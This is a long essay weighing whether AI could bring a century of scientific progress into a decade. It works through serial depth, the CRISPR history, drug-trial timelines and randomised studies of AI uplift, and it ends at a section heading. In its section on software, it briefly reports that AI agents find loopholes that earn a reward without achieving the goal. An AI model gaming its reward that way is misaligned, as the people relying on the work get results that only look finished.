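A *technology tree* is a network of discoveries in which each one depends on earlier ones. Its *serial depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain of discoveries that must come one after another. The *critical path* is the chain that takes the most time. It may not be the chain with the most steps, since three steps of ten years each take longer than ten steps of one year each. Speeding up work that is off the critical path doesn't shorten the total time.

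### The longest chain

Computer scientists have a rule for how fast a program can run on many processors. They call the total amount of computing its *work*, and the time its longest chain of dependent steps takes its *span*. With p processors,

running time ≥ the larger of (work ÷ p) and span

Suppose a research programme contains 1,000 researcher-years of work, and its longest chain of discoveries that depend on one another takes 20 years. Ten researchers need at least 100 years to finish it. Fifty need at least 20 years, and probably more, because some will be waiting for others. A million researchers also need at least 20 years. This limit comes from the order of the tasks, whereas Amdahl's law concerns tasks that stay slow.

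Suppose a century of progress in some field includes a chain of 20 discoveries, each requiring three years of thinking and then two years of experiments. The chain takes 100 years. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the experiments would still take 40 years, so progress would be only 2.5 times faster. For the chain to take ten years, the experiments for each discovery would have to take six months instead of two years.

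The speed of AI matters more here than the number of copies. If AI thought ten times faster than people, which is the low end of the range Amodei expects, the chain would take 46 years. A million copies thinking at human speed would still take 100 years, unless they could divide the thinking within a single step.

A laboratory could also start later steps before finishing earlier ones. To fit 20 two-year experiments into ten years, it would have to complete four steps in each two-year round. If every experiment had ten possible results, and each result called for a different next experiment, the laboratory would have to run 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 experiments a round, of which four would turn out to matter. AI might design them all with little effort. But scientists would need to know the possible results in advance, and no experiment could use anything that an earlier step in the same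 round had to create.

Reducing the number of experiments is more promising. If an AI could reliably predict three-quarters of the results, only five experiments would remain in the chain, and they would take ten years. Amodei expects some gain of this sort, with AI learning enough from a first round of experiments to narrow down the second.

### A thousand years in ten

Amodei is more open to a thousand years of progress in ten years than to a hundred years of progress in one, although both are a hundredfold speed-up on average. He reasons that researchers can pursue many lines of research at once, but must repeat experiments and hardware designs a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. If each round of experiments takes a year, they can complete ten successive rounds in ten years but only one in a single year.

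Amodei also argues that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another. That would help, but fitting a thousand years of progress into ten would also require the discoveries to form chains of only about ten rounds, and one would expect a thousand years of research to build much longer chains than a hundred years. If the length of the chains grew in proportion to progress, compressing a thousand years into ten would be as hard as compressing a hundred into one. Amodei's position makes sense only if most of the extra progress comes from working on more problems at once, and the only evidence he gives about that is his experience as a biologist.

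### From X-rays to gene editing

One chain of discoveries, from X-ray diffraction to human gene editing with CRISPR, took about a century. In 1912 Max von Laue and his colleagues found that crystals scatter X-rays in patterns, and scientists then learned to work out the arrangement of atoms from those patterns. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling applied this method to DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick used the results to work out its double-helix structure in 1953. In 1977 Frederick Sanger published a practical method of reading DNA sequences. In 1987 a Japanese group sequencing bacterial DNA came across the strange repeats now called CRISPR, and in January 2013 two American groups reported using CRISPR to edit genes in human cells.

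This chain also depended on discoveries from other lines of research. Sanger's method, for instance, needed an enzyme that copies DNA, which biochemists had found separately.

*The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), by the geneticist Eric Lander, describes the last 26 years in enough detail to distinguish delays caused by the lack of a tool from missed opportunities. The third column of the table is a judgement based on his account.

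| Period | What researchers achieved | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–93 | Francisco Mojica, a Spanish doctoral student, found similar repeats in a very different microbe | Missed opportunity: the first repeats attracted little interest |
| 1993–2003 | Mojica worked out that CRISPR was part of an immune system | Tool: databases of DNA sequences were too small |
| 2003–05 | He published the idea | Missed opportunity: four journals turned it down |
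| 2005–07 | A team that included scientists from a food company confirmed it in yogurt bacteria | Experiments |
| 2007–11 | Several groups showed how CRISPR cuts DNA and found its last missing component | Experiments, and a tool: faster sequencing |
| 2011–13 | Researchers made it work in a test tube, then in human cells | Experiments |

The ten-year wait in the second row is the longest. Mojica suspected that the answer lay in the *spacers*, the stretches of DNA between the repeats. He searched databases for matching sequences and at first found none. He tried again in August 2003, after the databases had grown, and checked about 4,500 spacers in a week. Of the 88 that resembled known sequences, two-thirds matched viruses or other invading DNA. A cleverer researcher running the same search in 1995 would probably have found nothing either, though one might have thought of sequencing more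 viruses and so shortened the wait.

Publishing the result took another 18 months. Mojica told Technology Networks (*Francis Mojica*) that one journal didn't find the paper interesting enough and another wanted more experimental proof.

This history weakens Amodei's use of CRISPR as an example of a discovery that came 25 years late. According to Lander, biologists in the 1980s had found an unexplained repeated DNA sequence and did not yet know it was part of an immune mechanism. The first papers proposing an immune role appeared in 2005. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer suggested using CRISPR for genome editing in 2008, only three years later. Making it work in human cells took several more years. Feng Zhang got a modest effect in April 2011 and then spent about a year improving it.

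Based on the table, missed opportunities account for roughly seven or eight of the 26 years. Without them, the work would have taken about 18 years, or only 1.4 times faster. AI could probably have saved more time than that by choosing better experiments. But Amodei himself quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who ranked new techniques ahead of new discoveries and new ideas as sources of scientific progress. The CRISPR case fits that ranking better than it fits the view that talent was the main constraint.

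Lander had a conflict of interest because he directed the Broad Institute, where Zhang worked, while it was in a patent dispute with the University of California over CRISPR. Critics accused him of playing down the work of Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who later won a Nobel Prize for it. This matters for judging who deserves credit for the advances of 2012, but much less for the dates used here, which come mostly from published papers.

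### Simultaneous discoveries

In 2005, two French groups also published evidence for CRISPR's immune role, both within eight months of Mojica's paper. In 2012, two teams independently reprogrammed CRISPR's cutting protein in a test tube. If discoveries usually went unmade for decades after becoming possible, researchers would rarely make the same one so close together.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. By 1961, Robert Merton had found 261 such cases, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. The essay *Progression of the Inevitable* gives several examples from chemistry, including the liquefaction of oxygen, in which the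 independent discoveries came within about a month of each other.

In such cases, more or better researchers would have brought the discovery forward by months. But the lists are a biased sample, because they leave out discoveries that nobody made until long after they became possible. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton analysed Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and found the pattern expected if inventors were interchangeable. Many discoveries could still have been missed, because interchangeable people picking problems at random would overlook some.

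In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people reaching for 1,000 apples as a model of scientific discovery. By chance, about 368 apples would have no hands on them, 184 would have two, and 61 would have three. The last two figures are close to the 179 double and 51 triple discoveries in Merton's data.

If research worked like this, scientists would find about 63 per cent of the discoveries that were possible at any one time. Unlimited AI researchers could find all of them, but that is only 1.6 times as many. Any further acceleration would have to come from earlier discoveries making later ones possible sooner. The comparison is crude, because real discoveries aren't equally easy to reach. A large stock of very difficult ones would barely show up in lists of simultaneous discoveries. Amodei thinks biology has hundreds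 of major discoveries that better scientists could make. The lists can't rule that out, but they give it little support.

### How deep is the tree?

There is no accepted measurement of the serial depth of science or technology. Economists and computer scientists have instead built models that suggest very different answers.

*Recombinant Growth* (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. The number of possible combinations soon exceeds what researchers can investigate, so progress depends on their capacity to turn combinations into something useful. AI would add a great deal of that capacity. If every pair produced one new idea, ten ideas would become 55 after one round of research, about 1,500 after two and more than a million after three. Most combinations are worthless, but combining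 ideas in this way could still produce enormous progress in very few successive steps.

A simulation that Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak built in 2006 suggests that discoveries can depend on long chains of earlier ones. Their program started with a simple electronic logic gate, combined parts at random, and kept any circuit that met one of a list of goals, so that it could use that circuit as a part in later ones. After about 250,000 steps, it had produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. There are about 10^177,554 possible functions with the same numbers of inputs and outputs, so random search would never have found this one directly. When Arthur and Polak removed simpler goals from the list, the program failed to reach the harder ones.

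An engineer who understands logic can design the same adder in an afternoon, without waiting for anyone to want the simpler circuits. The simulation is therefore evidence that blind search depends on a long chain of earlier steps, but much weaker evidence that researchers who understand what they are doing depend on one too. Better understanding could let AI skip steps that people had to take, but not steps that provide missing data, as Mojica's sequence databases did.

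Citations offer a way to study real chains of discoveries. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) followed citations among 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles, and found that patents connected to science were typically two to four citations away from it. But they measured the shortest route, and serial depth depends on the longest necessary one. The longest chain of citations would overstate that depth, because researchers cite plenty of work they could have done without.

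Even a perfect map would not settle what counts as one step. If each of the periods since 1987 counts as one, the chain from X-rays to gene editing has about nine steps, and it would fit into a decade if each step took 13 months. But the last step alone included more than a year of adjusting the system to work in human cells. The number of steps is therefore less informative than the shortest time in which researchers could complete the whole chain.

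### What urgency and money can compress

Crash programmes give some idea of that shortest time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century running ten times faster, with around 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. The real interval was more than six and a half years, from December 1938 to July 1945, and a tenth of that is about 240 days.

The first three and a half years passed before the United States set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. Greater urgency could have shortened that period. The project then spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. Much of the money paid for parallel work. Some engineers developed several ways to enrich uranium while others worked on plutonium, and construction at the Hanford plutonium works began before the pilot reactor had run.

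Some steps still had to wait for earlier ones. Physicists at Los Alamos had planned a plutonium bomb that fired one piece of the metal into another. In 1944, they tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off too many stray neutrons for that design to work. They couldn't have measured this before a reactor had produced the material. They switched to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium from all sides, and tested it a year later.

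The COVID-19 vaccines were faster. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine in March, and American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December. Governments paid for factories and doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The large trials also got results quickly because so many people were catching the virus.

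Amodei thinks the COVID vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. But the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine required two doses three weeks apart, and regulators wanted at least half the volunteers followed for two months after the second dose. Those waits alone add up to almost 12 weeks. Regulators could have approved the vaccine in two months only by accepting less safety evidence, which might have been the right choice in a pandemic.

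Bureaucracy did add some time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key meeting of the regulators' advisers came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Skipping that wait would have saved about a tenth of the time between the genome and the authorisation.

Both programmes also began after other researchers had made the discoveries they most depended on. The vaccine makers used chemically modified RNA, which Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had described in 2005, and a way of stabilising the virus's spike protein that came from work on earlier coronaviruses. If the virus had appeared in 2000, probably no amount of money could have produced the same vaccine within a year. The programmes are therefore good evidence that people can speed up the last steps in a chain of discoveries, but they don't show that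 the whole chain could go ten times faster. They also drew people and money away from other work, which is not possible for all of science at once.

### When researchers run out of parallel work

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out Trammell's model of how this happens in a footnote. Researchers take on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel first, so additional ones increasingly have to wait for earlier experiments to finish. The model replaces the usual equation with

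growth of A = θ × ln(S)

where A is technology, S is research effort, ln is the natural logarithm, and θ is a constant, unrelated to the θ in Jones's model of bottlenecks. They choose units so that, at the start, a 1 per cent increase in effort raises growth by 0.75 per cent, as in their main model. This requires ln(S) to start at 4/3. From then on, each tenfold increase in effort adds 1.7 times the original growth rate, whereas in the main model it multiplies the current rate by 5.6.

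In the conservative scenario, ln(S) rises from 1.33 to 17.45, so the growth rate reaches 13 times its starting value by the end of the decade. Because effort rises fivefold every year, ln(S) climbs in a straight line, and growth averages only about seven times its starting rate. The decade therefore contains about 70 years of progress. A century in a decade requires growth to average ten times its starting rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the tenfold speed-up they need with the final rate, not the average, and judge it close.

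This figure doesn't include fishing out. The table adds it, with MacAskill and Moorhouse's β of 2.4 and a baseline of 1.25 per cent growth a year.

| Scenario | Growth at the end of the decade, compared with the start | Average growth, compared with the start | Progress before fishing out | Progress after fishing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (effort grows 5-fold a year) | 13 times | 7 times | 70 years | 38 years |
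| Aggressive (25-fold a year) | 25 times | 13 times | 130 years | 53 years |

Their main model gives 280 and 670 years for the same two scenarios. In the logarithmic model with fishing out, research effort would have to grow about 18 million-fold *every year* to produce a century of progress in a decade. If this model is right, there is no longer the large margin that MacAskill and Moorhouse claim, and even a software feedback loop wouldn't restore it.

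The result depends on the initial effect of extra researchers, but not enough to make the claim true in the conservative scenario. If doubling effort doubled progress at the margin today, the decade would bring 90 years of progress before accounting for fishing out, instead of 70. If the marginal effect were half that large, the decade would bring 50.

However, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the logarithm as an illustration and don't fit it to data. It overstates progress in one respect, because it lets progress keep rising slowly with effort, whereas a strict chain of experiments would stop it from rising at all. It may understate progress in others. It treats AI only as more researchers, but AI that thinks faster would also shorten the chain. Adding the usual allowance for fishing out might also count some of the difficulty twice, if ideas have become harder to find partly because each depends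 on a longer chain of earlier ones. A better model would separate the number of AI researchers from their speed, but it would require an estimate of serial depth, which nobody has yet.

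## Which fields would speed up first

A field's speed depends on how long each step takes, as well as on how many steps must be done in order. A mathematician can start on the next proof as soon as the last one is right, while a researcher testing an Alzheimer's drug may wait years for one result.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested three conditions that make a scientific design problem suitable for AI. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise them, there must be too many possible designs to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. Predicting protein structures met all three.

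Those conditions concern whether AI can come up with a good answer. How quickly researchers can confirm it and move on depends on whether a computer can check the result, whether simulations can replace some experiments, how long an experiment takes, what the equipment costs, and whether the test subjects have to be people. The table compares seven fields on these five properties. Its entries are rough judgements, and each field contains faster and slower parts.

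| Field | Can a computer check results? | Are simulations reliable? | Time for one experiment | Cost of equipment | People as subjects? | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, for formal proofs | Rarely needed | Minutes to days | Computing only | No | Very large |
| Software and machine learning | Mostly | Rarely needed | Seconds to months | Low to very high | Rarely | Large |
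| Computational biology | Partly | For protein shapes, but not whole cells | Hours, then a week or more in the lab | Moderate | No | Large for predictions |
| Materials | Partly | For some properties | Days to months | Moderate to high | No | Moderate |
| Drug development | No | Not for whole patients | Months to years | Very high | Yes | Large for design, small for testing |
| Particle physics | Only the calculations | For known physics | Years, if it needs a new machine | Extremely high | No | Small for experiments |
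| Social science | Only the statistics | Rarely | Weeks to decades | Mostly low | Usually | Large for analysis, small for new evidence |

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly expect a "highly jagged" acceleration, led by fields where computers can verify the results. Jones puts pure mathematics and software design at the fast end, and drug development and particle physics at the slow end.

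### Mathematics in late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

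OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI says the model failed to solve thousands of the problems. The release shows that AI can produce a lot of mathematics quickly, but not how much it speeds up the field, because nobody has compared these results with what mathematicians would have achieved on the same problems.

Checking has been slower. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some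 proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

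In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which is half of another famous prize problem. The physicist and blogger Peter Woit raises a more basic objection in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He argues that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. Woit is a harsh critic of the announcement, but his objection doesn't depend on a mistake in the proof.

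The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a stronger case. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, which referees could hardly have read. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library had certified both the proof and the statement it proved, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

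As of December, Alpöge had not published a complete account that people could read, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said nobody yet fully understood the proof. That lack of understanding matters most if people have to build on the proof. AI systems might be able to use a checked result before anyone understands it, and sometimes people can too. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had already simplified his work, although the proof was still unverified and he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

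Mathematicians want more than to know which statements are true. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says that the point of mathematics has always been to build structures and understand them. By that standard, progress in mathematics has sped up less than the production of new theorems.

### Where computers can check only part of the work

Software comes closest to mathematics, because a computer can often test a program in seconds. But a program can pass all its tests and still be useless to the people who wanted it. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents are particularly good at finding loopholes that earn them a reward without achieving the goal. In machine learning, researchers can test small models much faster than large ones, which can take months to train.

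In computational biology, AI can check its designs against its own predictions, but the predictions may be wrong. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of BindCraft, which designs proteins to attach to chosen targets. When its developers used AlphaFold3 to screen designs, a substantial proportion of the predicted successes were false positives. Structure predictors also perform poorly on the flexible loops that antibodies use to recognise their targets, because there are too few measured examples to learn from.

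Laboratories can sometimes collect the missing data quickly. One group measured the stability of about 776,000 folded proteins under consistent conditions. A field can therefore move towards the fast end of the table if someone invents a way to run its experiments in bulk.

Materials science is in a similar position. AI can predict millions of new crystal structures, but researchers still have to make the promising ones and measure their properties. In one study that Ding cites, a model trained partly on failed experiments chose conditions for making crystals. Its choices worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for people's choices. This improvement reduces the average number of attempts per success by only about 12 per cent. Some experiments also need scarce elements, such as the rare earths in powerful magnets.

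Particle physicists may have to wait years for a machine such as the Large Hadron Collider before they can test a theory, and the machine can run only a limited number of experiments. Computers have already transformed some of the field's work. According to Jones, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that people still do a large share of the important research tasks.

Social scientists can analyse data almost instantly, but getting the data can take much longer. An economist who wants to use confidential American government records may have to apply to the Census Bureau, work at a secure data centre, and get approval before releasing any results. AI could write the application and the code, but it wouldn't speed up the approvals.

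Records of what people did under past conditions can show correlations, but researchers need further assumptions to establish what would happen under a new policy. An experiment can answer that more directly, but researchers studying how preschool affects adult earnings have to wait for the children to grow up.

### The case for a tenfold rate in biology

Amodei expects AI to increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, because he thinks they depend more on insight than on large budgets or long experiments. New tools would then speed up later research, as CRISPR did in genetics.

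Niko McCarty replied in *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay for Asimov Press, that biology needs better experiments and data before AI can have that effect. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows. Researchers hope to build a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to replace many experiments, but they would first have to learn much more about real cells.

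McCarty gives several reasons why experiments are slow. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which nearly all molecular biology requires, can take a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Unexpected problems can take far longer to solve. One laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its experiment.

The length of a week-long experiment matters less than it seems, because a laboratory could run about 520 of them back to back in ten years, enough for a very long chain of discoveries. Slow animal studies and problems that take six months to solve are harder to fit in. An AI might have suspected the gasket sooner, but it would have needed a camera or sensor that could detect the residue.

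Cost is another limit. Synthesising DNA costs about $0.10 for each letter of the genetic code, and a protein made of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, or about $300 of DNA. An AI could design a million such proteins fairly cheaply, but the DNA alone would cost $300 million. The price of synthesis fell 200-fold after 2000, but it has been flat or rising since 2020. The cost of reading DNA has fallen much more, from $100 million for a human genome in 2001 to $700 in 2021.

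McCarty and Amodei disagree less than their exchange suggests, because both expect AI to speed up biology. They differ on how much laboratory work has to come first. McCarty mostly objects to applying AI to the field as it is today. Amodei's forecast starts only once AI is better than a Nobel Prize winner, and he expects that AI to invent the missing tools. The falling cost of sequencing suggests that tools can improve enormously, but that improvement took 20 years.

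When AI contributes to a discovery in biology, its contribution can be hard to separate from the laboratory work behind it. If an AI identified a new enzyme using findings that a laboratory had spent several years collecting, the discovery would be weak evidence that AI could have made it quickly from scratch.

### How long a drug takes

McCarty leaves clinical trials out of his essay, but they take much of the time between an idea for a drug and its first use. In *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage takes and how often drugs fail. Their figures are old, but the stages are the same today. The last column is a judgement about what AI could change.

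| Stage | Years | Share that fail | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1 | 20% | Most of it |
| Turn it into a promising lead | 1.5 | 25% | Most of it |
| Refine the lead | 2 | 15% | Much of it |
| Test safety in cells and animals | 1 | 31% | Some of it |
| Phase 1: safety in a few people | 1.5 | 46% | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase 2: first evidence that it works | 2.5 | 66% | Planning and recruitment |
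| Phase 3: large trials | 2.5 | 30% | Planning and recruitment |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 9% | Paperwork |

The stages of drug development add up to 13.5 years, and only about 4 per cent of projects make it through all of them. Hassabis has said that AI might cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. If AI cut the first three stages to nothing, the total would fall to nine years, making the whole process 1.5 times faster. Any drug that AI designed after the first year of an accelerated decade would then not be ready before the decade ended, unless the trials also became shorter.

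AI helped design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for safety testing, compared with the 4.5 years in the table. In a phase 2 trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients who took 60 milligrams a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups. Larger and longer trials are still needed to confirm the benefit, and AI has done little to remove that need.

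AI could have a bigger effect by designing drugs that fail less often. Of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 12 reach the market. If none failed, about 8.5 times as many would reach it, which is close to Amodei's tenfold rate. But all 100 would then need phase 3 trials, instead of the 18 that get that far now, so companies would have to recruit more than five times as many phase 3 patients.

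Tomašev and colleagues stress this shortage of volunteers, which already delays trials or ends them early. Personalised treatments could make it worse. If AI finds that one disease is really ten, each needing its own drug, researchers will have on average a tenth as many patients to recruit for each trial.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so that it takes many patients to detect a benefit. A common rule of thumb for a trial that compares two equal groups is

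n ≈ 16 / d²

where n is the number of patients in each group and d is the size of the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations. A drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, but one with an effect of 0.8 needs only 25. Much better drugs could therefore get through much smaller trials, and this would relieve the shortage of volunteers.

To show that a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers have to follow people for ten years or find an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts who will develop it. AI could help find such a sign in existing data. Small trials are bad at detecting rare side effects. A drug that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 will probably harm no one in a group of 25. Amodei's tenfold rate is therefore more plausible for discoveries in biology than for treatments that patients can use within the same ten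 years.

### Can the fast fields make up for the slow ones?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still. The results from 2026 make the part about mathematics more believable, and mathematics may well be having the sort of decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

But proving a theorem doesn't by itself produce technology. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming that it or a more general version was true, so people could use those results before the proof. Similarly, most physicists already assumed that Yang-Mills theory was sound because its predictions match experiments.

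In October, OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. This surprising result could matter more because, if it is correct, faster methods may exist for tasks in computational biology and database management. Someone would still have to find versions that work well in practice.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that AI's mathematical ability could speed up medicine, engineering and other fields that depend on mathematics. This ability would help where missing mathematics holds researchers back, but it would not help much with the two-thirds of drugs that fail in phase 2, most of them because they don't work well enough in patients or aren't safe.

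The other objection is that most technologies combine several fields. A simulation can predict whether a new battery material will be stable, but engineers must still make the battery and find out how it ages. A slow field can therefore stop people from inventing a technology at all. This problem arises earlier than Baumol's cost disease, which economists usually use to discuss slow sectors and which affects how much each sector's gains are worth.

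A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all fields are fast and the other half make only ten years of progress in the decade. Suppose each technology draws on a given number of randomly chosen fields and advances only as fast as the slowest of them. The last column assumes that every fast field makes 280 years of progress, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation gives in their conservative scenario.

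| Fields each technology needs | Technologies that need only fast fields | Progress the fast fields must make for a century overall | Overall progress if they make 280 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 190 years | 145 years |
| 2 | 25% | 370 years | 78 years |
| 3 | 13% | 730 years | 44 years |
| 4 | 6% | 1,450 years | 27 years |

The averaging argument works in the first row, where 280 years of progress in the fast fields is enough for a century overall, but that amount is no longer enough once each technology needs progress in two fields.

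The result depends heavily on how many fields are slow. If only a fifth of fields were slow and each technology needed three fields, about half of all technologies would need only fast fields, and overall progress would amount to nearly 150 years' worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse name just two fields that might stand still, but in the earlier table only mathematics and software are clearly fast from an idea to a finished result.

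The calculation is also too pessimistic in one way, because a technology can use what is already known in a slow field without needing anything new from it. Programmers have created many new uses for the same phones, for instance, and AI could probably do the same for existing drugs, materials and machines. Engineers can also choose designs that avoid a slow step. Progress of this kind could be very fast for a while, but it would increasingly depend on a slowly growing stock of materials, instruments and medical knowledge.

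## What trials and case studies show about AI and working scientists

By late 2026, many scientists were using AI in their daily work, but it was still hard to say how much faster it made them. Most studies test AI as an assistant, whereas the claim of a century in a decade is about AI that can replace researchers. The gains from today's assistants, whether small or large, therefore wouldn't confirm or refute the claim. The studies are more useful for showing whether AI that does well on tests also helps people finish real work, and whether those people can judge how much it helps.

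### Randomised trials

People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, so the most reliable studies assign access at random. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to find out whether AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

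The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the others succeeded, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

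So few people finished that the trial couldn't show whether AI helped with the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. That range is consistent with no benefit, but it makes a very large one unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025.

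The models gave the novices usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for the assembly task. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, perhaps because these skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. An experienced biologist would be more likely to spot a wrong sequence but would need basic instructions less, so the effect on working scientists could be larger or smaller than the effect on novices.

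METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 software developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

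The developers' tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and even after the trial they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent.

This trial is a year and a half old, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that newer models might do better. They also chose an unusually hard setting for AI, because the projects were large, had strict standards and were already very familiar to the developers. The finding about self-reports has held up best. Developers who had just finished the work were wrong about whether AI had sped them up at all, which is some reason to doubt estimates from other satisfied users.

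METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it didn't work well. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so the results would understate its benefits. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure how long people spent on a task while running several AI agents at once.

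In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is "very weak evidence" about how much more. As AI gets more useful, it may become harder to find people willing to work without it.

One solution is to give everyone AI but vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of this method. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

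If four successive generations of models each brought a 1.8-fold gain like that, the total would be about tenfold (1.8⁴ ≈ 10.5). But the pilot used a task with one clear measure of success, and nobody had to decide what was worth studying. It also can't show how much faster the work went with either model than it would have without AI.

### The materials study that MIT disavowed

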